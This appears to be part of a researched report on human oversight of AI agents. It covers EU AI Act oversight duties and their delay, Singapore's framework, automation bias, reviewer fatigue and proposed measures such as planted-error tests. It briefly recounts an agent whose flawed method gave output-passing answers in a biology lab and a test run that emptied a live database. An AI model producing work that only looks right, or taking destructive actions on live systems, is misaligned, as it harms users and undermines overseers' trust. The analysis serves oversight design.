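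The AI Act's requirement on automation bias offers limited protection, because a supervisor can be aware of the bias and still click "approve". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that because the Act focuses on providers, it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, an employer who makes one person supervise five agents may increase the bias without the provider knowing.

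The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The requirement to give supervisors authority along with responsibility partly answers the objection about blame. But neither article limits how many decisions one person may have to make in an hour.

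The Act also doesn't say what share of errors a supervisor should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when supervisors understand a system well enough. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but would need something like a test with planted errors to find out whether the supervisor would press it in time.

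For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt from this requirement. Two inattentive reviewers could still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the delay covers Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already written a guide to Article 14, based on the 2024 version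 of the Act.

Unlike the AI Act, Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* was written specifically for agents. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published it in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's actions, and it warns about automation bias. Like AWS's tiers, these checkpoints reserve human attention for the most important decisions.

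### Careful review when the stakes are high

Anthropic tells people to review high-stakes changes themselves, although people approved most dangerous commands in its own experiment. The experiment doesn't refute this advice, because its testers answered a series of routine prompts on projects that weren't theirs. It didn't measure careful review by experts, such as an engineer who sets aside an hour to check one change to her company's payment system.

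The experiment doesn't support the advice either. People in the studies by Dissanayake and colleagues and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had more time, but they still missed about half of the errors or more. Careful review probably catches far more than 13.6% of serious errors, but nobody should assume it catches nearly all of them.

The biology lab offers an example of what experts can add. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's averages fell within the benchmark's tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the researchers examined the agent's method, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Passi and Singh report that the lab normally calculates an average for each fly first, so the researchers knew the method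 was wrong even though the answer looked right. This single success can't show how many similar errors experts miss.

Marking a prompt "high stakes" may not make people this careful because, according to Mitchell and colleagues, people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to slow analysis in the middle of a task. They criticise developers' guidance for neglecting this. AWS and Salesforce discuss the supervisor's role but not how people behave when they supervise for long periods, and Anthropic's guidance emphasises the user's initial instructions and the agent's requests for help. Anthropic has since published data on fatigue, but its main response was to replace routine human approvals rather than help people do them better.

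Several measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit high-stakes work. The harness could hold an action until someone has explicitly verified it. Reviewers could work in shifts, and the organisation could choose people who don't benefit from approving the work. It could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Suppose an agent is about to delete expired accounts from a live database, and the reviewer first writes down that there should be about 200. If a trial run then lists 41,000, the reviewer can tell that something is wrong even if the command looks reasonable.

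These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge their performance. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Most of the proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, so it isn't clear how much they would improve the supervision of agents.

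Careful review also depends on someone recognising that an action is high-stakes. A harness can hold every payment or production deployment for a named reviewer, so nobody has to make that judgement during a session. But such a rule might not have stopped the test run that emptied Bruno Lemos's live database, because running tests looks like routine work.
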